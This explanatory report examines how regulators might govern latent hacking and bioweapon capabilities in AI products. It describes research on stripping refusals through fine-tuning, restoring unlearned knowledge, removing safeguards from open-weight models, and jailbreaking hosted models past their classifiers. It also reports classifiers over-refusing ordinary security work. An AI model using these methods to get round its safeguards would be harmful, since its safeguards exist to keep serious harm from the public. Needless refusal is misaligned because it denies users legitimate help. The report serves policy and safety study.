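# Governing latent dangerous capabilities in AI products fine-tuned for benign use

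## What is a latent dangerous capability?

An AI model has a latent dangerous capability when it could help someone do serious harm, but this ability does not appear in normal use of the product built on it. Regulators have to consider such abilities because most AI products are adapted from shared general models. A few companies train these very large models at great expense, and those companies and many others then turn them into products. A homework tutor for fourteen-year-olds, an assistant for lawyers and a tool that finds security holes can all run on one model. The tutor's customers only see it explain fractions and mark essays, but the underlying model may also contain a good deal of knowledge about breaking into computer networks, acquired in its general training.

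The relevant abilities are cyber skills (finding and exploiting flaws in software) and knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The evidence on cyber skills is now hard to dismiss. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes that model, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a step up from earlier leading models. In later tests, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 out of 10 attempts, though AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders. The evidence on biology is less clear. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 overview from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which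 non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-person laboratory trial in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants finished the physical work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with more than 100 contributors, notes that evaluators have given chemistry less attention. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons requests was enough, and it began diverting most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

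### From training run to product

A homework tutor starts as a base model, which is trained long before anyone thinks of tutoring. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and clean them, removing duplicates and some harmful material. Then comes the main training run, called pre-training. The model is a network of simple computing units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and by the end the weights hold everything the base model has learned.

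A base model acquires its abilities together from its training data, without developers choosing them one by one. For example, a model that can write working software can also help write malware. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company that wants to sell an AI tutor will usually adapt an existing model and inherit its abilities.

The developer adapts the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. This changes the weights again. For the tutor, the examples might be a few thousand patient explanations of long division, and the developer might also reward the model for answers that human raters prefer. The model comes to behave like a tutor, but little in this training would remove what it learned earlier about network intrusion.

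Refusal training uses the same methods to teach a model to turn down harmful requests. Developers also construct their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. Large developers usually do this before giving customers access, so a tutoring company that fine-tunes the model starts with one that has already had refusal training.

The stages described so far change the model's weights, but the last one adds protections outside them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and filters. The most important filters here are classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. The company may also log conversations, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts, or check who a customer is before unlocking certain uses. All of these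 measures are safeguards, as is refusal training.

### Default behaviour and what people can get out of a model

The tutor's default behaviour is what it does when a pupil asks about, say, photosynthesis. Elicitation means getting a model to show what else it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and using a "scaffold", which is software that takes the model through repeated rounds of deciding and refining. AISI cites research estimating that the gains can match those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. An inspector who only tests the finished tutor with a few harmful questions may therefore see a far weaker system than a competent attacker could make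 of it.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the European Union's voluntary code for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. It defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model so that testers can measure the full range of capabilities that people could likely attain with it. For risk assessment, the code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must also match their testing to the abilities of likely misusers, and example methods include fine-tuning.

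A capability in this sense is a potential for harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, distinguishes this potential from actual harm, which also depends on the setting, the user's intent and any filtering of the output. A spotless safety record is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A million pupils could use the tutor for a year without incident even if the model were able to write a working exploit.

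According to CSIS, an alarming skill is dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends heavily on who is using it. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges, but it may be more useful to a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

"What people can get the model to do" is therefore an imprecise standard, because it depends on their skill and money. AISI treats these differences as part of the experiment, since malicious actors vary in technical ability, knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford. A failed attempt at elicitation is also limited evidence that a capability is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, acknowledges that current tests cannot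 rule out a given harmful capability. It says researchers still need to develop efficient ways of inferring rare or suppressed capabilities.

### Three states of a dangerous ability

If the inspector asks the tutor how to break into a hospital's network and the tutor politely refuses, its ability to help with the break-in could be in any of three states. Each would require the regulator to do something different.

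The model may never have learned the dangerous capability. Developers can aim for this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. This is the most reassuring case for a regulator, because every copy of the weights has the same gap in knowledge, but the gap is hard to verify. An inspector would have to trust a filter that ran over billions of examples, and Bengio and colleagues report that filters make errors and that whether a passage is harmful often depends on context. Filtering also has a commercial cost. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer that wants another version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train it separately. Some abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, since a model that teaches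 programming, for example, needs a fair amount of the knowledge used to break into computer systems.

Alternatively, the model learned the ability and later training, such as refusal training, suppressed it. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, often only suppresses it too. In experiments that Anthropic describes, a small amount of fine-tuning easily restored what an unlearning technique had seemed to remove. In these cases the inspector's test finds nothing, even though the ability is still in the weights. Whether that matters depends on who can retrain them, which the inspector has to learn from contracts and computer access rather than from the tutor's answers.

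A dangerous capability can also be latent because something outside the model, usually a classifier, blocks it while the ability itself remains intact. For example, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for vetted customers. With this kind of block, the regulator has to supervise how the company runs the classifier. The company can quickly loosen it without touching the model, so a certificate issued before launch may no longer describe the product. But the company can tighten it just as quickly, and may be able to see from its logs who has been trying to get around it.

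One product can contain all three. Its developer might have filtered virology out of the training data, trained the model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and left its hacking skills intact but used a classifier to block their use. A regulator who asks whether "the tutor" is safe then has to assess each of these capabilities separately.

### One tutor in three forms

How much these protections help depends on who can access the weights. For example, the same tutor, fine-tuned from the same highly capable model, could reach the public by three routes.

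In form A, the company that trained the model also sells the tutor and runs it on its own servers. This is a hosted model, so pupils send questions and receive answers but never see the weights.

In form B, a small education firm builds the tutor on another company's hosted model. The firm writes the standing instructions, picks the tools and designs the app, and it may also be able to fine-tune the model. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, explains that the customer supplies training examples through an online interface, and these update the model without giving the customer direct access to the weights.

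In form C, the maker releases the tutor as an open-weight model, a set of files that anyone can download, run, retrain and pass on.

| | A: the developer's own tutor | B: a small firm's tutor on a hosted model | C: a downloadable tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer | The developer | Anyone who downloads them |
| Who can fine-tune | The developer | The developer, and the small firm if the developer offers it | Anyone with enough computing power |
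| Who controls classifiers and monitoring | The developer | Mostly the developer; the small firm can add its own | Whoever runs the copy, and they may use none |
| What an ordinary user can alter | The prompt | The prompt | Everything |
| Who can fix a fault for every user | The developer | The developer, or the small firm if the fault is in its app | Nobody |

In form B, the small firm and the developer divide knowledge as well as control. The firm knows that its customers are children doing homework, and the developer knows what the model can do, but neither necessarily knows both. The developer may still be able to watch for attacks. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic that arrives through other companies' services. How close form B is to form C depends largely on fine-tuning. Stanford HAI argued, based on experiments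 with models from 2023, that customer fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones.

In form C, the outside block no longer works, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the classifier. Suppression stops only people who do not retrain the model. The strongest remaining protection is for the model never to have learned the capability, though a determined user could try to teach it. Release is also irreversible. Bengio and colleagues observe that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but that motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. This matters more because open-weight models are capable. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, they trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. A later AISI comparison found narrower gaps, but AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would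 repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The regulator's choice

A regulator can classify the tutor by what the company sells it for, or by what people can make its model do.

Classifying by purpose makes forms A, B and C all educational software. This is simple to administer, and it suits the harms a tutor might do to its pupils, such as teaching them falsehoods. But it doesn't distinguish a tutor whose weights are on a secure server from one that anyone can retrain. It also puts a tutor built on the world's most capable model in the same class as one built on a model that can barely do algebra.

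If products are classified by what their model can do, the tutor falls in the same class as the security tool that shares its model, and so does every recipe app built on it. In form B, the resulting duties could fall on a firm with ten employees that did not create the hacking ability and cannot measure it. The classification would also be unstable, because a new elicitation technique could change a product's class even if the product stayed the same. Export control law has faced a version of this problem with ordinary goods that also have military uses.

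The second standard is also harder to apply. A regulator can apply the first by reading the tutor's app store listing, but the second requires skilled testers, access to the tutor's underlying model, and a decision about how hard the testers should try.

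## How easily does fine-tuning bring suppressed abilities back?

Fine-tuning can strip a model's refusals with as few as ten training examples, and it can restore most of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. Researchers have shown both repeatedly, mostly on models much smaller than the leading ones. How much danger follows is less clear, partly because people use "recovery" for three different results.

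Suppose someone obtains the homework tutor's weights and retrains it until it explains how to break into a hospital's network. The tutor may already have had this ability, and the retraining only removed its refusals. Its maker may have suppressed the ability through unlearning, and the retraining restored it. Or the tutor may never have had the ability, and the retraining added it. In all three cases, an inspector would have got nothing useful from the tutor before the retraining and a good answer afterwards.

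A regulator should care which of these happened. If the retraining removed refusals or restored knowledge, the dangerous ability was already in the product at release, and the maker could have found it. If the retraining taught the tutor something new, the attacker supplied the knowledge and could have supplied it to any model of similar quality.

To tell restored knowledge from new knowledge, researchers need a control model that never had the knowledge and gets the same training data. Suppose an unlearned model and a model that never saw the material both score 40% on a biology test. After the same extra training, the unlearned model scores 60% and the control scores 45%. About 5 points of the unlearned model's 20-point gain then came from new learning, and the other 15 from something that was still in its weights.

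*UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in image generators, makes this comparison. The researchers made models forget one class of image, then retrained them on 20 examples. They retrained a control model, built without that class, in the same way. With photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the control, so some of the material had survived unlearning. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less than the control. Each result came from a single run, but the difference suggests that neither outcome is guaranteed. For a large language model, building the control means repeating pre-training without the dangerous material. Few researchers can afford that, so most of the evidence on language models is less direct.

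### The 2023 experiments on refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-Chat, Meta's open-weight model. Both had been through refusal training. According to their summary for Stanford HAI, ten explicitly harmful examples were enough to make both models respond to most harmful requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo this way cost less than $0.20.

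The retrained models helped with bombs and malware, although the ten examples covered neither task. The paper concluded that the fine-tuning had added no new behaviour and had broadly removed the guardrails on existing capabilities. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning removed refusals rather than taught new skills, since ten examples on other subjects could hardly have taught the models to write malware.

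In a second experiment, the training examples contained nothing explicitly harmful, and content moderation tools did not flag them. Fine-tuning on between 10 and 100 of these examples still produced a model that answered a broad range of harmful requests. A company that screens its customers' training data for dangerous content would therefore miss some attacks. The researchers then fine-tuned models on popular, entirely harmless datasets, which also weakened the models' safety, though by less.

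Also in 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's 70-billion-weight model. They used low-rank adaptation, which needs much less computing power because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This showed that the weakness was not confined to small models.

All of these models are now obsolete, but the finding still applies. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. They add that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo the effects of current methods for making models refuse or forget.

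The result is less certain to hold for hosted models, because the company running the model can test each customer's fine-tuned version before serving it and can withdraw it later. Stanford HAI's judgement that no available measure could guarantee prevention is from January 2024. Open-weight models can be fine-tuned and used without any such check, and fine-tuning on ten examples takes so little computing that a law assigning duties to modifiers by the computing power they use could easily fail to cover it.

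### Safeguards lost by accident

Qi's results on harmless datasets are the ones that should worry ordinary businesses. A firm that fine-tunes an AI tutor on long division doesn't want to weaken the tutor's refusals, and it has no obvious reason to check whether it has.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that later researchers have reproduced this effect across several families of open-weight models. They note that fine-tuning on medical, legal or programming data can weaken refusals even when the data contains no harmful examples. However, in one audit of publicly released models, safety results differed between benchmarks even within a single model family, so a fine-tuned model that passes one safety test may fail another.

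*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that scores both safety and output quality, found that harmful behaviour could return after harmless fine-tuning while quality held steady or improved. If the small education firm checks only whether its tutor has become better at explaining long division, it could therefore miss the harmful behaviour and conclude that the fine-tuning went well.

The largest figure comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), in which fine-tuning three audio models on harmless audio raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as high as 87.12%. The researchers used a filter to select the audio, so this is closer to a worst case for harmless data than to what a typical customer would experience. It still shows that pointing to harmless training data is a poor defence if nobody tested the resulting model.

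Researchers disagree about why this happens. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or its effects may be concentrated in a small share of the weights that later training overwrites. Pre-training uses vastly more data than safety training, so a model may return towards its earlier behaviour as soon as anyone trains it further. Other researchers attribute the damage to the new data, for example to how closely it resembles the data used in safety training.

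The disagreement matters because if safety occupied its own small region of the weights, developers could protect that region while a customer fine-tuned the rest. Seth and colleagues point to research which found that safety and capability changes do not separate so cleanly. If that is right, repairing one may damage the other. They think the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the loss, because the fault is in the adapted model, not the original. In the tutor's case, that developer could be a firm with ten employees.

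### Restoring what unlearning removed

Unlearning is supposed to do more than refusal training because it targets the knowledge itself. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) tested how durable unlearning is in three small open-weight models, the largest being Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion weights. It measured biology knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark covering knowledge that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself.

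The original Qwen3-8B scored 64.8%. A standard unlearning method, which trains the whole model to do worse on the dangerous material, lowered this to 38.9%. Das and Roy then fine-tuned the unlearned model on 100 biology questions they had held back. After 25 training steps, each a single small adjustment of the weights, it scored 61.0%.

The recovery fraction expresses this as a share of what unlearning had taken away:

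recovery fraction = (score after attack − score after unlearning) ÷ (original score − score after unlearning)

For Qwen3-8B this gives (61.0 − 38.9) ÷ (64.8 − 38.9) = 22.1 ÷ 25.9, or about 85%. The scores are averages over repeated runs, and the spread between runs gives that figure an uncertainty of roughly 6 percentage points.

Das and Roy's own method, LOCUS, looks for the parts of the model that carry the dangerous knowledge and then changes only those. The table gives their scores for both methods, with recovery fractions calculated from those scores.

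| Model and unlearning method | Original score | After unlearning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps | Recovered at 25 steps | Recovered at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 64.8 | 38.9 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, LOCUS | 64.8 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 58.4 | 25% | 76% |
| Gemma-3-4B, standard | 60.9 | 38.6 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 86% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B, LOCUS | 60.9 | 39.0 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 24% | 74% |
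| Phi-4-mini, standard | 58.6 | 40.5 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 82% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini, LOCUS | 58.6 | 39.8 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 22% | 74% |

LOCUS clearly slows the attack. After 25 steps, the model has regained about a quarter of its lost score, compared with more than four fifths under the standard method. But Das and Roy are too generous in describing Qwen3-8B's score at 100 steps as "substantially suppressed". By then the model is 6.4 points below its original score and 20.6 points above its unlearned one. It gained 7.2 of those 20.6 points between steps 50 and 100, so its score had not levelled off when the test stopped. Their description elsewhere of "delayed rather than prevented recovery" fits these results much better.

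Standard unlearning left the model with some of the relevant knowledge, which an attacker would have had without doing anything. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The original Qwen3-8B beat guessing by 39.8 points, and standard unlearning removed 25.9 of those points, or about 65%.

Das and Roy's fine-tuning test has no control model that never had the knowledge, so some of the rise in scores could come from the models learning new biology from the 100 questions. But new learning alone is unlikely to have brought all three models under the standard method to within half a point of their original scores.

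Other experiments get around the missing control by retraining on data that doesn't contain the answers. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a small number of biology examples also restored knowledge of hacking. Biology examples cannot teach hacking, so that knowledge must have survived the unlearning. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale, in which relearning a few items reopened a shared pathway and revived other items that the researchers had left out of the retraining.

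The studies conflict on how closely the fine-tuning data must relate to a suppressed ability to restore it. *Beyond Forgetting* found that unrelated examples restored nothing, whereas Tse and colleagues cite work that broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated examples. The methods attacked were different, which may explain the conflict. In either case, the attacker does not need a collection of dangerous documents, so it is harder to prevent recovery by controlling access to them.

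Retraining can also raise a model's score on dangerous material by repairing general damage from unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes a model whose accuracy on general questions unlearning had reduced to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. Retraining raised its score on the dangerous material by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%, so much of the apparent recovery came from repairing the general damage. Researchers should report a general score alongside the dangerous one to make such cases visible.

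The recovery fraction also has a weakness, because it depends on how much the unlearning removed. If unlearning removed only 3 points and an attack restored 2, the fraction would be 67%, and random variation could account for most of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that score changes after an attack are hard to compare when models start from different levels. It recommends choosing models with nearly equal scores after unlearning and comparing how they do on fresh questions after the attack.

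*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports what may be the most troubling result for an inspector. The model Yi-6B scored 78.90 on a body of material before unlearning, 0 after it, and 78.21 after retraining, a recovery of 99%. Before the retraining, adversarial prompts, jailbreaks and examples placed in the prompt had all failed to bring the knowledge back, so an inspector limited to asking questions would have certified that it was gone.

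A good unlearning score before an attack does not predict a good score afterwards. In three of the models in *TRIAGE*, the unlearning methods that scored best before the attack let the most suppressed ability return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* tries to predict recovery from a model's internal workings. Its measure correlates with later recovery across models (0.35), but too weakly to replace an actual attack, and it cannot predict which facts will return.

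### Larger models have more to uncover

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, studied how the difference between models with and without safeguards changes with model size. They tested Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, separately, by editing the weights without training.

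The "safety gap" is the difference in a model's "effective dangerous capability" before and after someone strips its safeguards. This capability is estimated by multiplying the model's score on WMDP, which measures knowledge, by its rate of compliance with a set of openly dangerous questions, 283 of them on biological weapons. A model that knows a great deal but always refuses scores zero, and so does one that always complies but knows nothing.

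Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, while models stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95%. Stripping them barely changed their knowledge scores, as one would expect if the safeguards had only suppressed answers. Those scores rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

The growing gap follows from this arithmetic. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models, the product would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from about 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. These figures are illustrative, since the real compliance rates varied by model and method. A regulator who tested only the safeguarded versions would see almost no difference between the two models. In the actual results, most original models stayed below 0.05 whatever their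 size.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they studied two model families, whose safeguards were not designed to resist tampering, and that they could fine-tune the 405-billion-weight model only in a compressed form. They also note that multiplying the two measures assumes a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones in WMDP. If it is less accurate on dangerous questions, the product overstates the danger.

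Larger models are somewhat protected because they are more expensive to retrain. Their package could not handle the largest Llama on a machine with eight high-end chips, and open models have since grown. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's total as 816 billion weights. Tse and colleagues accordingly expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk from fine-tuning at the frontier. But one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which others can then download without knowing how to train a model. Training skill may also become less scarce. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering for an attacker, which would leave cost as the main obstacle.

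### What multiple-choice scores leave out

Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, which are cheap to run, repeatable and safe to publish, but far removed from the harm regulators worry about. Picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it unprompted, and much easier than growing a virus. A model whose WMDP score rises from 39% to 61% has regained some ability, but the score does not show whether it could help a novice past a step where they would otherwise get stuck. In the laboratory trial described earlier, AI help made no significant difference.

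Multiple-choice tests can also fail to detect damage to a model. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed models' safeguards by fine-tuning, the models' answers to harmless open-ended questions became 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but their multiple-choice scores showed no sign of this. The loss was smaller in larger models. Editing the weights directly left the quality of answers almost unchanged, so an attacker doesn't have to accept a worse model.

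A high recovery fraction is therefore evidence that unlearning failed to remove knowledge, but it does not measure how dangerous the model is. A strong model that recovers half its knowledge could be a greater concern than a weak model that recovers 99% but had little to begin with.

### When a developer attacks its own model

A developer can better estimate how easily fine-tuning restores suppressed abilities by attacking its own model before release, with better tools and harder tests. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models this way. OpenAI did test gpt-oss-120b like this before releasing its weights in August 2025.

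In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. They then tried to teach it more, training it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

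Retraining raised the biology scores substantially. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training for that skill. OpenAI's o3, a model from earlier in 2025, did better than the retrained model on all but one of the internal biology tests. The two models scored about the same on tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit.

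Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and using a web browser better. This suggests that the attack mainly exposed what the model already knew and helped it look up the rest.

The hacking results barely changed. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early.

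OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either field. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models and judged that it added little to what people could already download. They did not retrain the other models, so if anything the comparison understated those models' capabilities. But they acknowledge that relying on such comparisons is risky, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

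The test probably did not reach the highest capability that fine-tuning could produce. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9 of them. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. It mainly still objected that OpenAI had not published the thresholds for "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not show them to METR, so outsiders can check the scores but not the conclusion drawn from them.

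METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published review, though METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then, without bad intent, publishes the weights for others to build on.

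The hacking result is probably the most out of date. It depended on gpt-oss being poor at long tasks with tools, and developers have since worked hard to improve this ability. Meta, for example, says it built Muse Spark Open for coding and agentic work, meaning many-step tasks done with tools. If such a model no longer stops early or uses its time poorly, the same attack could have a very different result. Tse and colleagues now recommend that developers treat worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before any open-weight release, and repeat them after any material change to a model's training, tools or agent abilities.

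## How much can prompting recover from a hosted product?

People who can only send prompts to a hosted model have recovered some of its blocked abilities, but much less than they could get from its weights. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. Around its launch, outside experts needed only hours to get answers to individual hacking questions, but none found a method that reliably took it through a long attack.

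Fable 5 is a useful case because its underlying ability has been measured. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted customers, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products reports how Mythos 5 performs with its safeguards off. Given known crashes in an older version of Firefox, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, succeeded in 8.8%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these rates overstate what either model could do to a real user, but the difference between them is still a fair indication of how much ability the safeguards block.

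### How the classifiers work

Anthropic screens Fable 5's traffic for hacking in two stages. A probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while working on an answer. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier, and whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results.

When a question triggers the classifier in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice about the switch. For companies building on Fable 5 through the developer interface, the request is blocked by default and a reason is given, but they can choose to fall back to Opus 4.8. A small firm selling a homework tutor would therefore have to decide what a pupil sees when a question about computer viruses triggers the classifier.

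Anthropic trained the hacking classifier on examples of forbidden conversations and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It favoured long tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible. In one benchmark, the model tries to build exploits for the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. They evidently detect many attacks only once the work is under way, so testing the product with single questions would miss much of what they do.

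### The safety margin and its price

Much of the work of defending computers looks like attacking them, so Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include ransomware. High-risk dual uses include exploit development and penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's system with permission. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

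Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. They also block a large part of the third on purpose, along with some benign requests. Anthropic calls this the safety margin. A slightly disguised attack may look like low-risk work, and the margin lets the classifiers block it anyway. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

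At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's own figure counts justified blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not an error rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about security, while the safeguards mainly hinder those who do. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complaining that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post. Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards.

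The margin also makes independent measurement harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56% because of its safeguards. An inspector who tests the public product measures the model and its classifiers together. To learn what the classifiers block, the inspector needs access to the unguarded version, which only the developer can grant.

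Anthropic has changed what it restricts several times since. At the end of June it tightened the hacking classifier, which then flagged more harmless coding requests. In August it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1, the September successor, lets anyone look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says that searching compiled programs for flaws is more often done for offensive purposes.

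### What the launch tests found

Anthropic published the results below in the June system card, including those of the outside testers.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two single-task jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
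| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
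| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |

Anthropic's launch announcement cites the 1,000 hours of testing as evidence for Fable 5's safeguards, but this evidence is limited because the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind a similar classifier and a probe trained for that model. They also had no access to the developer interface, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A determined criminal would have fewer restrictions. The private bounty did test Fable 5 itself, but it was brief and Anthropic vetted the participants.

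AISI's result deserves the most weight because its testers are independent specialists who had the final launch version. They made progress quickly, but by release they had not reliably extracted complete long attacks and were still trying. AISI cautioned that, because its schedule was tight and it had to adapt its methods, the time its testers took does not show how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

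Two later tests came from outside Anthropic. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the AI security group 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The group lost access before it could finish testing, so 11 is a minimum. The trend agrees with Anthropic's results, but a count of working techniques gives little information about how much harm each one would allow.

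Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful goals, from hate speech to malware, with no human expert involved. An attack succeeded only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. These are the rates for the attacks that all three models faced:

| Model | All harmful goals | Cybersecurity goals |
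|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 9.24% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.28% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 1.17% |

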